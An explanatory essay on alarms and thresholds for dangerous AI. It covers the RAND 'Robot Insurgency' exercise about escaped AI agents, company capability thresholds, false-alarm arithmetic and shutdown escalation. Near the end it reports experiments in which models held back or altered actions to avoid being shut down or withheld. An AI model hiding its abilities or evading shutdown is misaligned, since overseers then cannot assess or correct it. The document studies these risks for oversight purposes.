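RAND, an American research organisation, has tested what happens when officials face an AI attack unprepared. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the president's top security advisers. Seven of the 50 players were current or former senior American officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts.

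In the first half, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks hit other countries. The players could not tell who was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move on Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they might want China in a coalition. If it was an AI that had escaped human control, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. They could not prepare to fight China and work with it at the same time.

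The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting power stations and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. They also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but doubted that the government knew which ones they were or could switch them off.

In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The players now agreed that there was a threat, and in every run they wanted to strike back, but they lacked the means and didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using weapons that destroy electronics with a pulse of energy. Players in every run also wanted a back channel to China set up in advance. The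 two governments announced one more than a year after these runs. In the two runs that discussed what to tell the public, players disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

Nobody in the exercise doubted that something terrible had happened. An alarm set at, say, 20 deaths would have gone off on the first day, but the players still wouldn't have known whom to act against. People who choose an alarm based on harm therefore also need to agree on who will establish the cause and whom the others will believe. The exercise is weaker evidence of what a real government would do, because the players had two hours and the designers had chosen the suspects.

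Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had similar trouble in a later set of exercises, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026). They played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used an AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. Without agreed triggers for declaring a national crisis, the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. The government in the scenario also depended on FlowGPT's developer for an account of the risks, and because it had funded the developer, acting against the company meant admitting a mistake.

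### Two thresholds that companies reached

AI companies have set thresholds for themselves, and in 2026 two of them announced that they had reached one, or might have.

OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy called cyber capability "critical" if, for example, a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 it said it could no longer rule out critical cyber capability.

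The halt that outsiders could see covered some experimental models and had come in July, after the break-in. By October, people outside the company were using its next model, Astra. This does not prove that the company broke a promise, since the policy allowed development to continue once safeguards were in place, and being unable to rule something out is weaker than finding it. But the wording leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the alarm has gone off.

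The announcement does not seem to have worked as an alarm. The official action that month, such as California's hearing and Alabama's subpoena, concerned the break-in. Politicians of both parties reacted quickly only in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI development, and it applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. This is unusual and to the company's credit, because an alarm based on a forecast gives people more time to respond than one that requires proof.

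However, Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to halt development, so reaching the threshold did not commit it to stopping. Its measures that month included the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait, which at least gives staff time to examine a new model before it helps build the next one.

Outsiders could check only part of the claim. Five days before the announcement, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

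Anthropic made the announcement in a document for investors, nine days before it sold shares to the public. The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17% on their first day. Many things move a share price, but the announcement clearly didn't scare investors away, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research may look like a good investment. California's government was more worried. Its proposals of 18 November include a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Officials had been working on them since September, though, so Anthropic's announcement can't have been the main cause.

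### Moved lines, false alarms and silent ones

Whoever sets a threshold can later change it, and some changes are necessary. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it requires a state department to review that definition every year because the technology changes. A change is suspicious when a company loosens a rule just as it is about to break it. SB 53 doesn't forbid this, but it requires large developers to publish any material change to their safety policies within 30 days, with a justification, so rivals and journalists can at least see what changed.

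False alarms are harder to avoid, because a sensitive alarm for a rare danger is usually wrong when it goes off. Suppose there is a 2% chance each quarter that some company builds an AI able to take over. A loose threshold catches 90% of such systems but goes off in 5% of safe quarters. A strict one catches 60% and goes off in 0.5% of safe quarters. The last row of the table shows how the loose threshold performs if four in five dangerous AIs hide their abilities perfectly.

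| Threshold | Dangerous AIs caught | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of danger when no alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Strict | 60% | 71% | 0.8% |
| Loose, but most dangerous AIs hide | 18% | 7% | 1.7% |

With the loose threshold, nearly three in four alarms are false. That is tolerable if the response is a two-week pause, but not if it is a national blackout. The United States' colour-coded terrorism scale, used from 2002 to 2011, showed how a warning can lose its meaning. The national level never fell below the middle colour and seldom came with advice on what to do.

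*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) matches the response to the type of danger. Accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, call for automatic cut-offs that people can quickly reset, as on a stock exchange. If an AI is deliberately resisting, people would escalate in steps, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and, at the extreme, power supplies. Each step would need authorisation, because shutting off the power could itself kill a great many people.

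Even an automatic rule that is easy to apply can backfire if people rush to act before it takes effect. In January 2016, China introduced a stock-trading halt to calm traders. Many seem to have sold early because they feared being unable to sell later. The market closed early twice in four days, and regulators dropped the rule. AI companies might similarly hurry to finish a training run before an expected threshold stopped them.

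Hiding mainly makes an alarm's silence weaker evidence of safety. In the example, a quarter without an alarm lowers the estimated chance of danger from 2% to 0.2% if AIs don't hide, but only to 1.7% if most dangerous ones do. If AIs were hiding, people who relied on the alarm would feel much safer than they were. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments in which models held back or changed their actions when they inferred that testers might otherwise shut them down or refuse to release them. The experiments don't establish that the models had a larger plan, but a model would need the same skill to stay below an alarm's threshold on purpose.

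People could instead tie alarms to things an AI cannot easily fake, such as the computing power used to train it or how much of a company's research runs without human review. These are poorer measures of danger, so they would produce more false alarms. The measurements would also have to come from records the AI could not edit.

No list will include every sign that turns out to matter. In the Oman Observer article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, the former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency (2021 to 2025) proposes a standing council. Its members would regularly ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent signals is, and what they should do now if it is true. The council could therefore respond to signs that nobody had listed. But its assessments would be classified, so they would make the threat clearer to a few officials, and the public would learn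 the conclusions only if a government chose to announce them.
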